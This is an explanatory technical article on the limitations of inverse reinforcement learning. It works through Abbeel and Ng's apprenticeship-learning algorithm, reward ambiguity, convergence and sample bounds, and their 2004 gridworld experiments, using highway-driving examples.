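# Limitations of inverse reinforcement learning: known dynamics, linear reward features and repeated solution of the control problem

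## What inverse reinforcement learning does and what it takes for granted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives every situation a score. The methods start from recordings of an expert and look for scores under which the expert's behaviour would do well. Usually they then compute new behaviour that also does well under those scores. In ordinary reinforcement learning, by contrast, an engineer writes the reward function and an algorithm finds the behaviour by trial and error.

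For many tasks, writing the reward function is the hard part. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) use the example of highway driving. A good driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the curb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and doesn't change lanes too often. Turning that list into a reward function requires putting a number on each item, and Abbeel and Ng did not believe they could do this confidently, even though both could drive. They report that in practice engineers adjust the numbers by hand until the robot behaves as intended. A young adult instead learns to drive by watching a teacher drive.

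### The highway as a decision problem

The standard model for such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). For a car on a three-lane road, a state includes everything that bears on the next decision: the car's lane, its speed and the gap to the nearest car in each lane. The actions include steering left, braking and holding course. The dynamics, or transition probabilities, give the chance of each possible next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on how the car reached the present state. A start distribution gives the probability of beginning in each state, and the reward function assigns the points.

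A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step of delay. A crash with a reward of −5 ten steps from now lowers the return by about 1.7 if γ = 0.9 and by about 4.5 if γ = 0.99. The number of steps that matter is called the horizon and is roughly 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

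The control problem is to find the policy with the highest expected return for a given reward and given dynamics. If the MDP is small and fully known, dynamic programming solves it exactly; otherwise reinforcement learning has to approximate the answer from experience. IRL starts with a model that lacks a reward function and with demonstrations, which are the recorded trajectories of a competent driver.

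### Copying the driver, or working out what the driver wants

The direct way to use the recordings is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the driver's action from each recorded state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), describes the steps as collecting the demonstrations, choosing a form for the policy (such as a linear model or a neural network), choosing a loss that measures how far the predicted action is from the driver's, and adjusting the parameters until the loss is small. This is supervised learning, and a large part of its appeal is that nobody has to know the dynamics, guess at a reward or solve a control problem.

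The well-known weakness of cloning is covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the policy reaches when it drives. A cloned policy that steers a few centimetres wide reaches a position slightly unlike any in the recordings, predicts a little worse there, and drifts further. The expert rarely drifted, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. One remedy is DAgger, in which the cloned policy drives, the expert gives the right action for each state it reached, and the policy is retrained with those answers added to the dataset. Gammelli and colleagues rate DAgger highly effective across many tasks, but it needs an expert who can keep supplying actions for new states.

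Most IRL algorithms, as Gammelli and colleagues outline them, alternate between adjusting the reward to explain the demonstrations better and adjusting the policy to maximise return under the new reward. The reward updates form the outer loop, and the inner loop, which updates the policy, is itself a control problem.

The textbook illustrates the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing an expert's routes. A cloned policy may learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has little basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. An IRL method might instead infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, a preference that applies to every street on the map.

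### Why anyone wants the reward

Abbeel and Ng write that the whole field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". They offer this idea as a reason to try learning the reward, but they do not set out to prove it.

The highway example shows how much shorter a reward can be than a policy. With 3 lanes, 10 speeds and 20 possible gaps in each lane, there are 3 × 10 × 20³ = 240,000 states, and a policy written as a table needs an entry for each. A reward built from the six considerations in Abbeel and Ng's list needs six weights. But recovering a policy from those weights also requires the dynamics and a way to solve the control problem, so the reward is shorter partly because it leaves out information that a separate model has to supply.

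The stronger motive for learning a reward is probably the hope that it will transfer to new conditions. Suppose it rains and braking distances double. The right action at a given speed and gap changes, so the cloned policy is out of date, but the driver's preferences are the same. Adams, Cody and Beling (2022), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, conclude that someone who learned only a policy needs new demonstrations, while someone who learned the reward can compute a new policy for the new dynamics. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, make the same contrast but qualify it with "in principle", for reasons explained below.

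Economists have long relied on the same idea. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both fields, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The rate has varied so little that past purchases alone cannot show what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) therefore estimated consumers' preferences from how they bought and traded cars under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates. They estimated that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue from cars and cut carbon emissions.

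In machine learning, the largest published real-world application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Barnes and colleagues (2024) used 110 million trips to infer travellers' route preferences, including how they weigh traffic against distance, hills or scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The reward function had 360 million parameters, so they evidently didn't choose the method to get a succinct reward function.

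### Where the problem came from

In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked which costs a given controller could be minimising, and answered the question for linear systems with quadratic costs. The work that followed is called inverse optimal control. In the late 1980s the economist John Rust extended models of one-off choices to choices made over time. He estimated people's preferences by searching over candidate reward functions and solving the decision problem again for each one. This method already had the outer and inner loops of IRL, more than a decade before the first IRL algorithms. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, brought the question to machine learning. As Adams and colleagues summarise it, he took as given the agent's behaviour in varying circumstances, the information reaching the agent and a model of the environment,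 and he proposed no algorithm. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem for MDPs and supplied three algorithms. Two assume that the expert's whole policy is known, and the third needs only a finite set of recorded trajectories. Ng and Russell wanted to use IRL for apprenticeship (learning a skill from an expert) and, in science, for finding out what reward a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising.

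### Many rewards fit the same driving

Ng and Russell also ran into a problem that has occupied the field ever since, which they call degeneracy. A large set of reward functions makes the observed policy optimal. The simplest example is a reward that is zero everywhere. Every way of driving then has a return of zero, so all of them are optimal, including the expert's. Doubling all the rewards also doesn't change which policies are optimal.

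A less obvious family of alternative rewards causes a bigger problem. Each is made by choosing any number h(s) for each state s and adding γ·h(next state) − h(present state) to the reward at every step. The γ·h that the car gains on entering a state equals what it loses, after discounting, one step later, so the additions along a trajectory cancel except for −h(start state). No policy can influence that term, so the ranking of policies stays the same. This is called potential-based reward shaping.

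Let h be 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. Moving into the middle lane then adds 0.9 to the reward, staying there subtracts 0.1 per step, and leaving subtracts 1. Read literally, the new reward implies that the driver strongly likes moving into the middle lane but mildly dislikes being in it, yet it fits the recordings exactly as well as the original reward does.

This is harmless if the policy is only needed for the same road, but not if the dynamics change. Suppose the learner stores its reward as a table over states and actions, and "steer towards the middle lane" carries the 0.9 bonus because steering always worked on dry asphalt. On ice it works half the time. The correct bonus for an attempt is now 0.45, but the table still gives 0.9, and a car that fails to change lanes can receive it again on the next try. Rawat and Rust describe the same failure on a larger scale.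 A self-driving car may do well in town and fail on rural roads if its designers inferred its reward from city traffic without separating the drivers' preferences from the city's dynamics.

According to Villin and colleagues, demonstrations from a single MDP narrow the reward only to a set of alternatives specific to that MDP, and the learned reward transfers only to dynamics that are similar enough in the relevant respects. Theoretical work they cite shows that observing the same expert under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve the ambiguity, but someone has to find or build the second environment and collect demonstrations there.

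Rawat and Rust give a starker example. Much of current IRL assumes that the expert sometimes chooses worse actions, and that the probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with its long-run value. Under that assumption, a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the expert chooses each action explains the behaviour perfectly. But this reward is just the cloned policy on a logarithmic scale, so it is no shorter than the clone and no more likely to work elsewhere. Any advantage of IRL over copying must therefore come from restrictions on the reward, since an unrestricted reward can fit the data perfectly without improving on the clone.

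Inverse reinforcement learning methods add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Ng and Russell prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. They also penalise large rewards, which pushes most states towards a reward of zero, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Maximum-entropy methods choose the explanation that assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations require. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) starts from prior beliefs about which rewards are plausible and produces a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. Abbeel and Ng avoid having to choose, because their algorithm guarantees only a policy that earns about as much as the expert under the expert's true reward, whatever that is, and not that it will find the reward itself.

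Economists more often fix the reward of one action by assumption. Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, did this in a study of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always quit, and the model sets the reward for quitting at zero. With that reward fixed, they could estimate the rewards for reading on and predict how readers would respond to paywalls at different points in a story. The assumption may well be mild here, but fixing a reward at the wrong value makes the other rewards wrong, and possibly the predictions too. No one could detect the mistake from the recorded behaviour alone, because the model would still fit it perfectly.

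### The three requirements

Besides the rule for choosing a reward, classical IRL requires three things, all present in Abbeel and Ng's set-up. The dynamics must be known, because without them the algorithm can't compute what a driver with a given reward would do. The reward must be a weighted sum of known numerical features, such as the car's speed or whether it has just hit something, so that only the weights remain to be found. And each time the estimate of the weights changes, the algorithm must solve the control problem in full again.

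## The Abbeel and Ng algorithm step by step

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm guesses at the expert's reward again and again, but the guesses are only a means. The goal is a policy that collects the same amount of every feature as the expert does, since such a policy also earns the same return. The algorithm needs four inputs:

- an MDP without its reward function
- k features, which turn each state s into a list φ(s) of k numbers between 0 and 1, for example a 1 if the car is in the middle lane and a 0 if it isn't
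- an estimate, from the recordings, of how much of each feature the expert collects
- a routine that solves the control problem for whatever reward it receives

The true reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w·φ(s), with unknown weights w. Weights can be negative, as the weight on collisions presumably is. The absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The expert may be trying to maximise this reward without quite succeeding.

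### Why matching the features is enough

If γ = 0.9 and a trip begins with two steps in the middle lane and a third in the right lane, then after three steps the middle-lane feature totals 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 and the right-lane feature totals 0.9² = 0.81. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are k numbers, one per feature, each the average of that feature's total over all the trips the policy could produce.

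The learner estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, by averaging each feature's total over the recorded trips. This doesn't require a model of the road. The recordings are finite, but discounting keeps the missing part small. With γ = 0.99, everything after the first 459 steps adds less than 1 to any feature's total, out of a possible 100.

Feature expectations are useful because they determine the return:

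expected return of π = E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π)

The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the sum. This step relies on the reward being linear. If the penalty for tailgating depended on speed multiplied by closeness, two drivers with the same average speed and average gap could earn different returns if only one of them sped up when the gap was small.

Now suppose the learner finds a policy whose μ(π) lies within a distance ε of μ_E. Writing ‖x‖ for the ordinary length of a vector,

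|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality: the inner product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. The second step holds because a vector has length at most 1 if the absolute values of its entries sum to at most 1. So the learned policy's return is within ε of the expert's.

The inequality holds for every allowed w, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) accordingly treats feature matching as a way to keep the gap to the expert small under all linear cost functions. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that matching is also necessary. If the learner collects a different amount of even one feature than the expert does, their returns will differ under a reward that puts all its weight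 on that feature.

### The loop

The algorithm builds a collection of policies and stops when some mixture of them has feature expectations close enough to the expert's. With a mixture, the agent picks one policy at random at the start of each trip and follows it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its members' feature expectations, so a 50/50 mixture of policies with (10, 0) and (0, 10) has (5, 5).

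1. Pick any policy and compute its μ.
2. Choose weights w under which the expert outperforms what the learner has found so far. Let t be the size of the expert's lead.
3. Stop if t ≤ ε.
4. Solve the control problem for the reward w·φ.
5. Compute μ for the resulting policy, add the policy to the collection and go back to step 2.

The algorithm relies on linearity at step 2, which compares policies by their μ alone. It needs the dynamics at step 4, because the best policy for a reward depends on what the actions do, and again at step 5 (and at step 1 for the first policy). Step 5 can instead run the policy in a simulator and average the totals, but the simulator must then model the dynamics accurately. Step 4 is the control problem that the algorithm must solve again on every pass, and steps 2 and 3 take much less computation.

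Abbeel and Ng give two versions of step 2. The max-margin version finds the w of length at most 1 that gives the expert the widest lead over the best policy in the collection. This resembles Ng and Russell's rule of preferring rewards that separate the expert from the alternatives, though the limit on the length of w turns their linear program into a quadratic one. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, does the same calculation to find the widest gap between two groups of points. Here one group contains only μ_E and the other contains the μ of every policy found so far. t is the distance from μ_E to the nearest mixture of those policies, and w points from that mixture towards μ_E.

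The projection version does without the quadratic program. It keeps a single running mixture, whose feature expectations are μ̄, and sets w = μ_E − μ̄ and t = ‖μ_E − μ̄‖. After each solve it draws the line from μ̄ to the new policy's μ and moves μ̄ to the point on that line nearest the expert:

μ̄ ← μ̄ + α(μ − μ̄), with α = (μ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ − μ̄‖²

The number α is the new policy's share of the mixture, and all the older shares shrink by a factor of 1 − α.

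*Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) identified this as a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a convex set. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, and the set contains the feature expectations of every possible mixture of policies. The set's corners come from deterministic policies, and there can be too many to list, up to |A|^|S| for |A| actions and |S| states. The Frank–Wolfe method only needs the corner that lies furthest in a given direction w, and solving the control problem for the reward w·φ finds it.

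### A worked example

Let γ = 0.9, so no feature's discounted total can exceed 10. One feature is 1 whenever the driver chooses the middle lane for the next step, and the other is 1 whenever the driver chooses the right lane. (Features may depend on actions as well as states.) Always choosing the middle lane gives μ = (10, 0), and always choosing the right lane gives μ = (0, 10). A third policy stays in the left lane most of the time and has μ = (2, 2). The expert has μ = (6, 4), and the learner starts from this third policy.

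For the projection version, the first weights are (6, 4) − (2, 2) = (4, 2), a vector of length 4.47. Under these weights the middle-lane policy scores 40, the right-lane policy 20 and the dawdler 12, so the control routine returns the middle-lane policy. On the line from (2, 2) to (10, 0), the point nearest the expert is (5.29, 1.18), which is 2.91 away. The run continues like this:

| Solves so far | Running mixture μ̄ | Weights w | Distance t | Policy the next solve returns |
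|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (4, 2) | 4.47 | middle lane |
| 1 | (5.29, 1.18) | (0.71, 2.82) | 2.91 | right lane |
| 2 | (4.24, 2.94) | (1.76, 1.06) | 2.06 | middle lane |
| 3 | (5.21, 2.45) | (0.79, 1.55) | 1.75 | right lane |

The algorithm finds both useful policies in the first two solves, and every later solve returns one of them again. The distance keeps falling, but more and more slowly, because the running mixture can shrink the dawdling policy's share but never remove it. That share is still 47 percent after two solves and 24 percent after ten. The projection version stops after eleven solves with ε = 1, but would need more than a thousand with ε = 0.1.

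The max-margin version solves the same first two control problems and then stops. Once it has all three policies, it can mix them in any proportion, and a mix of 60 percent middle lane and 40 percent right lane gives exactly (6, 4).

This example overstates the max-margin version's advantage. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld test, the two versions converged at similar rates, with projection slightly ahead. But the cause of the slowdown is general. An expert who is optimal for some reward lies on the boundary of the attainable set, as this one does on the edge between (10, 0) and (0, 10). Zahavy and colleagues explain that the known fast rates for the plain Frank–Wolfe method don't apply on the boundary.

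Their remedy is the "away step", which takes weight off the worst policy in the mixture when doing so gives a steeper descent than adding a new policy. In the lane example, the method first chooses an away step on the fifth pass. This cuts the distance from 1.54 to 0.32, where an ordinary step would reach only 1.39. Zahavy and colleagues prove that with away steps the number of solves grows only with log(1/ε), and the modified method clearly beat the original in their gridworld and driving tests. The bound also depends on a geometric constant, determined by the dynamics and features, whose value the proof does not give. If that constant is tiny for some task, the method may still need a great many solves.

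### Turning a collection of policies into a driver

When the max-margin version stops, it has a collection of policies and no single answer. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to finish.

One way to choose a policy from the collection is to have a person test the policies and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving experiments. The stopping rule t ≤ ε means that, whatever the true weights w are, at least one policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert. The person never has to examine more than k + 1 policies because, by a standard result in geometry, k + 1 of them are enough to form the best mixture.

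The designer still has to recognise the good policy. If the true weights are (0.2, 0.8), the expert earns 4.4, the right-lane policy earns 8 and the middle-lane policy earns 2. A designer who picks the wrong policy does much worse than the expert, and the theorem does not guarantee against this. Choosing by inspection works if the designer can recognise good driving, as most people can, even if they couldn't write down the weights.

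The other way is to use the mixture itself. A second quadratic program finds the proportions, or the projection version can track them as it runs, as in Zahavy and colleagues' pseudocode. The mixture's return is then within ε of the expert's, without any human judgement. However, the mixture in the example stays in the middle lane for the whole trip on 60 percent of trips and in the right lane on the other 40 percent. If the expert changes lanes partway through every trip, none of the mixture's trips will look like the expert's.

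*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) showed how to turn any mixture into one ordinary policy with the same expected return. For each state and action, the method adds up the discounted number of times each member of the mixture takes that action in that state, weighted by the member's share. In each state, the new policy chooses actions in proportion to these sums. Suppose the state records the car's lane and every trip starts in the middle. From the middle lane, the 60/40 mixture chooses "middle" a discounted 0.6 × 10 = 6 times and "right" 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 times. The combined policy therefore moves right with probability 0.4/6.4 = 1/16 at each step in the middle lane, and once in the right lane it stays there. Its feature expectations are again (6, 4). The conversion requires the visit counts for every member, which are computed from the dynamics.

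So the expert, the mixture and the combined policy may drive in three different ways and still have identical feature expectations. Ziebart and colleagues object that Abbeel and Ng provide no rule for choosing among the many policies that match, and supply one with their maximum-entropy method. The choice doesn't affect the guarantee on return, but it matters for predicting what the expert will do, or if someone cares about something the features leave out.

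### How many solves and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng's Theorem 1 says that both versions stop after at most

O( k / ((1−γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1−γ)ε) ) )

passes through the loop. The O hides a constant, but the proof contains an explicit formula:

number of solves ≤ ln( √k / ((1−γ)ε) ) / ln √(1 + (1−γ)²ε²/k)

The paper's gridworld has k = 64 and γ = 0.99. The largest possible return is then 1/(1−γ) = 100, so ε = 1 is an error of 1 percent of the maximum. With these values, the numerator is ln 800 ≈ 6.7 and the denominator is about 0.00000078, so the upper bound is roughly 8.6 million solves of the control problem.

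Theorem 2 covers the error from estimating μ_E. To get within ε of the expert's return with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1−γ))² · ln(2k/δ)

trajectories. With δ = 0.05 that comes to about 10 million trajectories. At 459 steps each, the expert would have to make 4.6 billion recorded decisions. And since the proof reserves half of ε for sampling error, the loop has to run until t ≤ ε/2, which raises the allowance to about 38 million solves.

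In both formulas, ε and γ appear only as the product ε(1−γ), which is the error as a fraction of the largest possible return. An error of 10 percent lowers the figures to about 56,000 solves (again before reserving any of the error for sampling) and 100,000 trajectories. In their driving experiments, Abbeel and Ng ran the loop 30 times on one two-minute recording of each driving style.

Theorem 1 is so loose because of how its proof measures progress. Let t be the distance from the running mixture μ̄ to the expert's μ_E. The control routine returns the policy whose μ lies furthest in the direction from μ̄ to μ_E, so the new μ is at least as far along that direction as μ_E, but it may also lie far off to one side. If D is the greatest possible distance between the new μ and μ_E, the line from μ̄ to the new μ passes within t·D/√(D² + t²) of μ_E. Each solve therefore multiplies the distance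 by at most D/√(D² + t²).

The proof sets D to √k/(1−γ), which is 800 here, and replaces t by its final value ε in every step. At a distance of 800, the factor is 0.71, a reduction of 29 percent from one solve, but substituting ε gives a reduction of only 0.00008 percent. Using the actual distance at each step gives 1/t² ≥ n/D² after n solves, so t reaches 1 within 640,000 solves instead of 8.6 million. This removes the logarithm from the bound. Zahavy and colleagues obtained the same improvement, up to a constant, from the standard analysis of the Frank–Wolfe method.

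The value of D is also too pessimistic for many tasks. A distance of 800 means that one policy has every feature on all the time and another has every feature off. In the gridworld, each feature marks one of 64 regions, and the agent is always in exactly one of them. The feature totals therefore always sum to 100, no two policies can be further apart than √2 × 100 ≈ 141, and the bound drops to about 20,000 solves, which is still far more than 30. The bound is still loose because it assumes that every solve returns a policy as far to the side as possible. A worst-case proof has to cover that case, but an ordinary road or grid rarely produces it. The bound is similarly loose in the small lane example. With k = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the original bound is 1,062 solves, while the two versions took eleven and two.

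The sample bound has a simpler flaw. Its proof requires the whole vector of estimates to be accurate in Euclidean distance, which allows for all 64 estimates being off by the maximum amount at once. But the weights sum to at most 1 in absolute value, so errors in the estimates can't change the return by more than the largest error in a single feature. Using this removes the factor k and cuts the requirement from 10 million trajectories to about 157,000. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, Syed and Schapire proved a bound without that factor for their own algorithm and, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, wrote that they believed the same analysis applied to the projection version. Even the smaller requirement allows for extremely erratic demonstrations, and far fewer trajectories are enough when the expert's trips are all much alike.

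Syed and Schapire's algorithm also needs a number of solves that grows with log k instead of k log k, but its constants are large. For k = 64 and an error of 1, with every inner calculation exact, their formula gives about 1.7 million solves, which is a fifth of the original figure but more than the 640,000 given by a careful reading of the original proof. The slower growth becomes an advantage when there are hundreds of features.

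### When the inputs are only approximate

The geometric argument assumes that the control routine finds the best policy and that some policy or mixture of policies has the feature expectations μ_E. In practice, both assumptions hold only approximately.

Ambainis and Lim (2025), in *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning*, reworked the proof for a control routine that returns a policy slightly short of the best. In their analysis, the shortfall has to stay below roughly ε². Near the end of the run, the weights w = μ_E − μ̄ have length about ε, so the expert's lead over the running mixture under those weights, w·(μ_E − μ̄), is about ε². A routine with a larger error may return a policy no better than the mixture. For a target distance of ε = 0.1, each solve has to come within about 0.01 of the best return under the current weights. Their proof also corrects a slip in the original, which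 at one point limits the length of a feature vector by k/(1−γ) where √k/(1−γ) is enough. Taken literally, the larger limit would allow about 550 million solves.

The other problem comes from estimating μ_E. If the recordings include an unusual amount of light traffic, the expert may appear to combine speed and safety better than any policy could on average. The estimate then lies outside the attainable set. If it lies more than ε outside, the test t ≤ ε never succeeds and the loop, as written, runs forever. Abbeel and Ng deal with this in a longer version of their paper by proving convergence to a small ball around the estimate, wide enough to reach the attainable set. According to Ambainis and Lim, errors from the other calculations widen the ball but don't change the bound on the number of solves. The projection version must also keep the share α between 0 and 1, since otherwise a policy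 could enter the mixture with a negative probability.

### A guarantee about performance, not about the reward

Both theorems cover the policy's return, not the recovery of the expert's true reward. In the lane example, the expert's (6, 4) is optimal only if both lanes have the same weight, either positive or zero. Yet the max-margin version matches the expert exactly after trying two unequal sets of weights, (0.89, 0.45) and (0.24, 0.97). The expert earns 7.2 under the first set, where the middle-lane policy earns 8.9, and 5.3 under the second, where the right-lane policy earns 9.7. Someone who took either set for the expert's preferences would conclude that the expert drives badly. The final margin test does allow the right weights, (0.71, 0.71), but they tie with the uninformative (0, 0).

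The weights direct the control routine towards whatever the current mixture lacks. In the projection version they alternate, favouring the middle lane on one pass and the right lane on the next. This is a limitation for anyone who wants to reuse the learned reward on a wet road. The algorithm's guarantee covers only the policy, and only on the road where the expert drove.

The guarantee also ties the apprentice to a poor expert's performance. Syed and Schapire write that the apprentice does almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly". Suppose the expert in the lane example were a poor driver with feature expectations (3, 3). Matching would reproduce (3, 3), even though a 50/50 mixture of the middle-lane and right-lane policies collects (5, 5). If the designer knows that both features are desirable, the mixture is better by 2 for any weights that sum to 1. Syed and Schapire's algorithm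 finds such improvements by maximising the worst-case lead over the expert instead of minimising the distance between their feature expectations. The designer must specify in advance whether each feature is good or bad, and loses this protection if a sign is wrong.

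## What the 2004 experiments showed about beating supervised imitation

Abbeel and Ng compared their algorithm with behavioural cloning only by experiment, not in either theorem. They used a gridworld, a board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. They also taught a simulated car five styles of driving, but didn't train a cloned policy on the same recordings, so their evidence that learning a reward beats supervised imitation comes entirely from the gridworld. IRL outperformed three rather weak competitors there by a wide margin.

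### The board and its expert

The board measures 128 by 128 cells, or 16,384 states. The agent can try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30 percent of the time it moves at random instead. Abbeel and Ng divided the board into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, with one feature for each region.

To generate a reward, they gave each region a weight of zero with probability 0.9 and a random weight between 0 and 1 with probability 0.1, then rescaled the weights to sum to 1. A typical board had about six rewarding regions, and they discarded boards with fewer than two. Every trip started in a random cell, γ was 0.99, and the expert followed the optimal policy for the true reward.

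The expert's behaviour can be complicated even when rewards are sparse. Suppose one region has a weight of 0.3 and another has 0.2. An agent that reaches a region can more or less stay there, so the region is worth about 100 times its weight, discounted by the time it takes to arrive. The richer region is the better destination unless it is more than about 40 steps further away, since 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67 ≈ 0.2/0.3. Because some moves fail, the agent advances only 0.7 cells per step on average, or 28 cells in 40 steps. The line where the expert switches from one destination to the other can run through the middle of a region.

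### Three ways to copy the expert

The simplest baseline repeats the expert's action in any cell that appears in the recordings and acts at random in any other cell. The other two work region by region. One picks directions at random in every cell of a region, with the same frequencies as the expert's moves there. The other always takes the expert's most common direction in the region.

Abbeel and Ng varied the number of recorded trips from 1 to 100,000 and measured each method's return as a fraction of the expert's, averaged over 20 boards. They tested IRL with all 64 features and with only the features of the rewarding regions. The second version was given the regions that mattered, but not how much each one mattered.

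IRL came close to the expert's return after only a few demonstrations, far fewer than the other methods needed. It needed even fewer when the regions that mattered were known in advance. With few demonstrations, the region policies did better than the method that memorised the expert's actions, but they never matched the expert's return, however many demonstrations they learned from.

The memoriser has no such limit. Once its table covers every cell, it reproduces the expert's policy, but filling the table takes many trips. Because trips start at random, only 46 percent of cells have been a starting point after 10,000 trips, and nearly all have after 100,000. Trips also cover the cells they pass through, but this raises coverage least in remote corners that few routes cross.

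### Why a few trips were enough

Ten recorded trips of 100 steps cover at most 1,000 cells, or 6 percent of the board, so a memoriser usually starts in a cell it has never seen and wanders at random. A random walk takes about 256 steps to get a typical distance of 16 cells from its start, and by then the discount has reduced any reward to 8 percent of its value. The expert covers 16 cells in about 23 steps, when a reward still has 79 percent of its value. Even when the memoriser reaches a recorded route, it has a 15 percent chance at every step of slipping sideways off it.

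Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, give the same reason for not using a state-by-state copy of the expert's actions as a policy. In a large state space, such a copy is undefined in many states unless the number of samples is enormous. They suggest that a method with a model of the environment may need less data because the model helps it generalise to states the expert seldom visits.

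Suppose that in a single demonstration the expert crosses two empty regions in 23 steps each and settles in a third. The discounted feature totals are then about 21, 16 and 63. Suppose also that the learner starts with a random policy that collects about 1.6 in every region. In the projection version, the first weights are the expert's totals minus the learner's, which gives 19 and 15 for the regions the expert crossed, 61 for its destination, and −1.6 for each of the other 61 regions. The control routine returns the best policy for those weights, which heads for the destination from every cell, so one demonstration and one run of the routine are enough to specify an action in all 16,384 cells.

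This policy is not yet as good as the expert's because it ignores the other rewarding regions. But trips from other parts of the board reveal other destinations, and a typical board has only about six.

The weights don't have to be accurate either. In the example with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, suppose the learner estimates that the richer region is only 1.3 times as rewarding as the poorer one, when the true ratio is 1.5. It will then choose the poorer region whenever the richer one is more than 26 steps farther away, instead of 40. This makes no difference from most starting cells. Where it does, the two destinations are close in value, and the mistake reduces the return by at most 13 percent.

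The majority-vote policy has 64 entries, one direction per region, so it is as compact as the reward function, yet it fails. Compactness alone therefore does not explain the result, which Abbeel and Ng attribute to "learning a compact representation of the reward function". Within a rewarding region, the best direction depends on the agent's position. To avoid leaving, the agent should go south near the northern edge and north near the southern edge. If the majority vote is "south", the agent walks out of the region. The vote in the next region probably sends it back, so it shuttles across the border and spends about half its time outside.

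Learning 64 reward weights works better than learning 64 directions because the control routine uses the weights to compute a separate decision for every cell. This computation requires the transition probabilities for all 65,536 combinations of state and action. The routine uses them to work out how to reach the destinations inferred from the demonstrations.

### What it was worth to know the right features

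The one-trip example also suggests why the smaller feature set helped. With all 64 features, the learner assigned weights of 19 and 15 to two regions that the expert only crossed. More trips from different starting cells would correct this, but a learner given only the features for the rewarded regions avoids the error without them.

Theory gives conflicting estimates of this gain. The number of demonstrations in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee depends on the number of features, k, and not on the size of the board or the complexity of the expert's policy. Going from 64 features to 6 reduces their original bound by a factor of about 15, but it reduces the tighter version, which lacks the factor k, by only 30 percent. In the experiment, the learner did need fewer trips with the smaller set. This result doesn't show which formula describes the gain better, because both describe the worst case and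 the learner needed far fewer trips than either requires.

The learner given six features instead of 64 also knew a lot in advance, since there are about 75 million ways to choose six regions out of 64 and it was given the right one. Syed and colleagues treat the number of features, when all weights are positive, as a measure of how much the learner already knows about the reward. A learner with one feature knows the reward completely, while a learner with a separate feature for every state-action pair knows essentially nothing about which policies are better than others. This board would need 65,536 features for that, so even the learner with 64 started with considerable knowledge.

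### What the comparison left out

Abbeel and Ng compared the methods only by how much effort they required from the expert. They explain that they mainly wanted to know how many times an expert must demonstrate a task before the learner can perform it, and that they did not use the demonstrations to learn the dynamics. The IRL learner had the exact transition probabilities and an exact solver, and the comparison did not account for either advantage. This is a fair way to compare methods if an expert's time is expensive and a good simulator already exists.

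But the baselines didn't use the model, so the test can't separate the benefit of learning a reward from the benefit of planning with a model. A fairer baseline would memorise the demonstrated actions and, in an unfamiliar cell, plan the quickest way back to a recorded one. It would need no learned reward, only a bonus for reaching a recorded cell. It would very likely close part of the gap, though the 2004 results don't show how much.

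The supervised baselines were also at opposite extremes of flexibility. Abbeel and Ng concede in a footnote that the region policies are too crude to represent what the expert does, but add that this crudeness gives those policies their early lead over the memoriser. The memoriser can represent anything the expert does, but it doesn't apply what it learns about one cell to the cells beside it.

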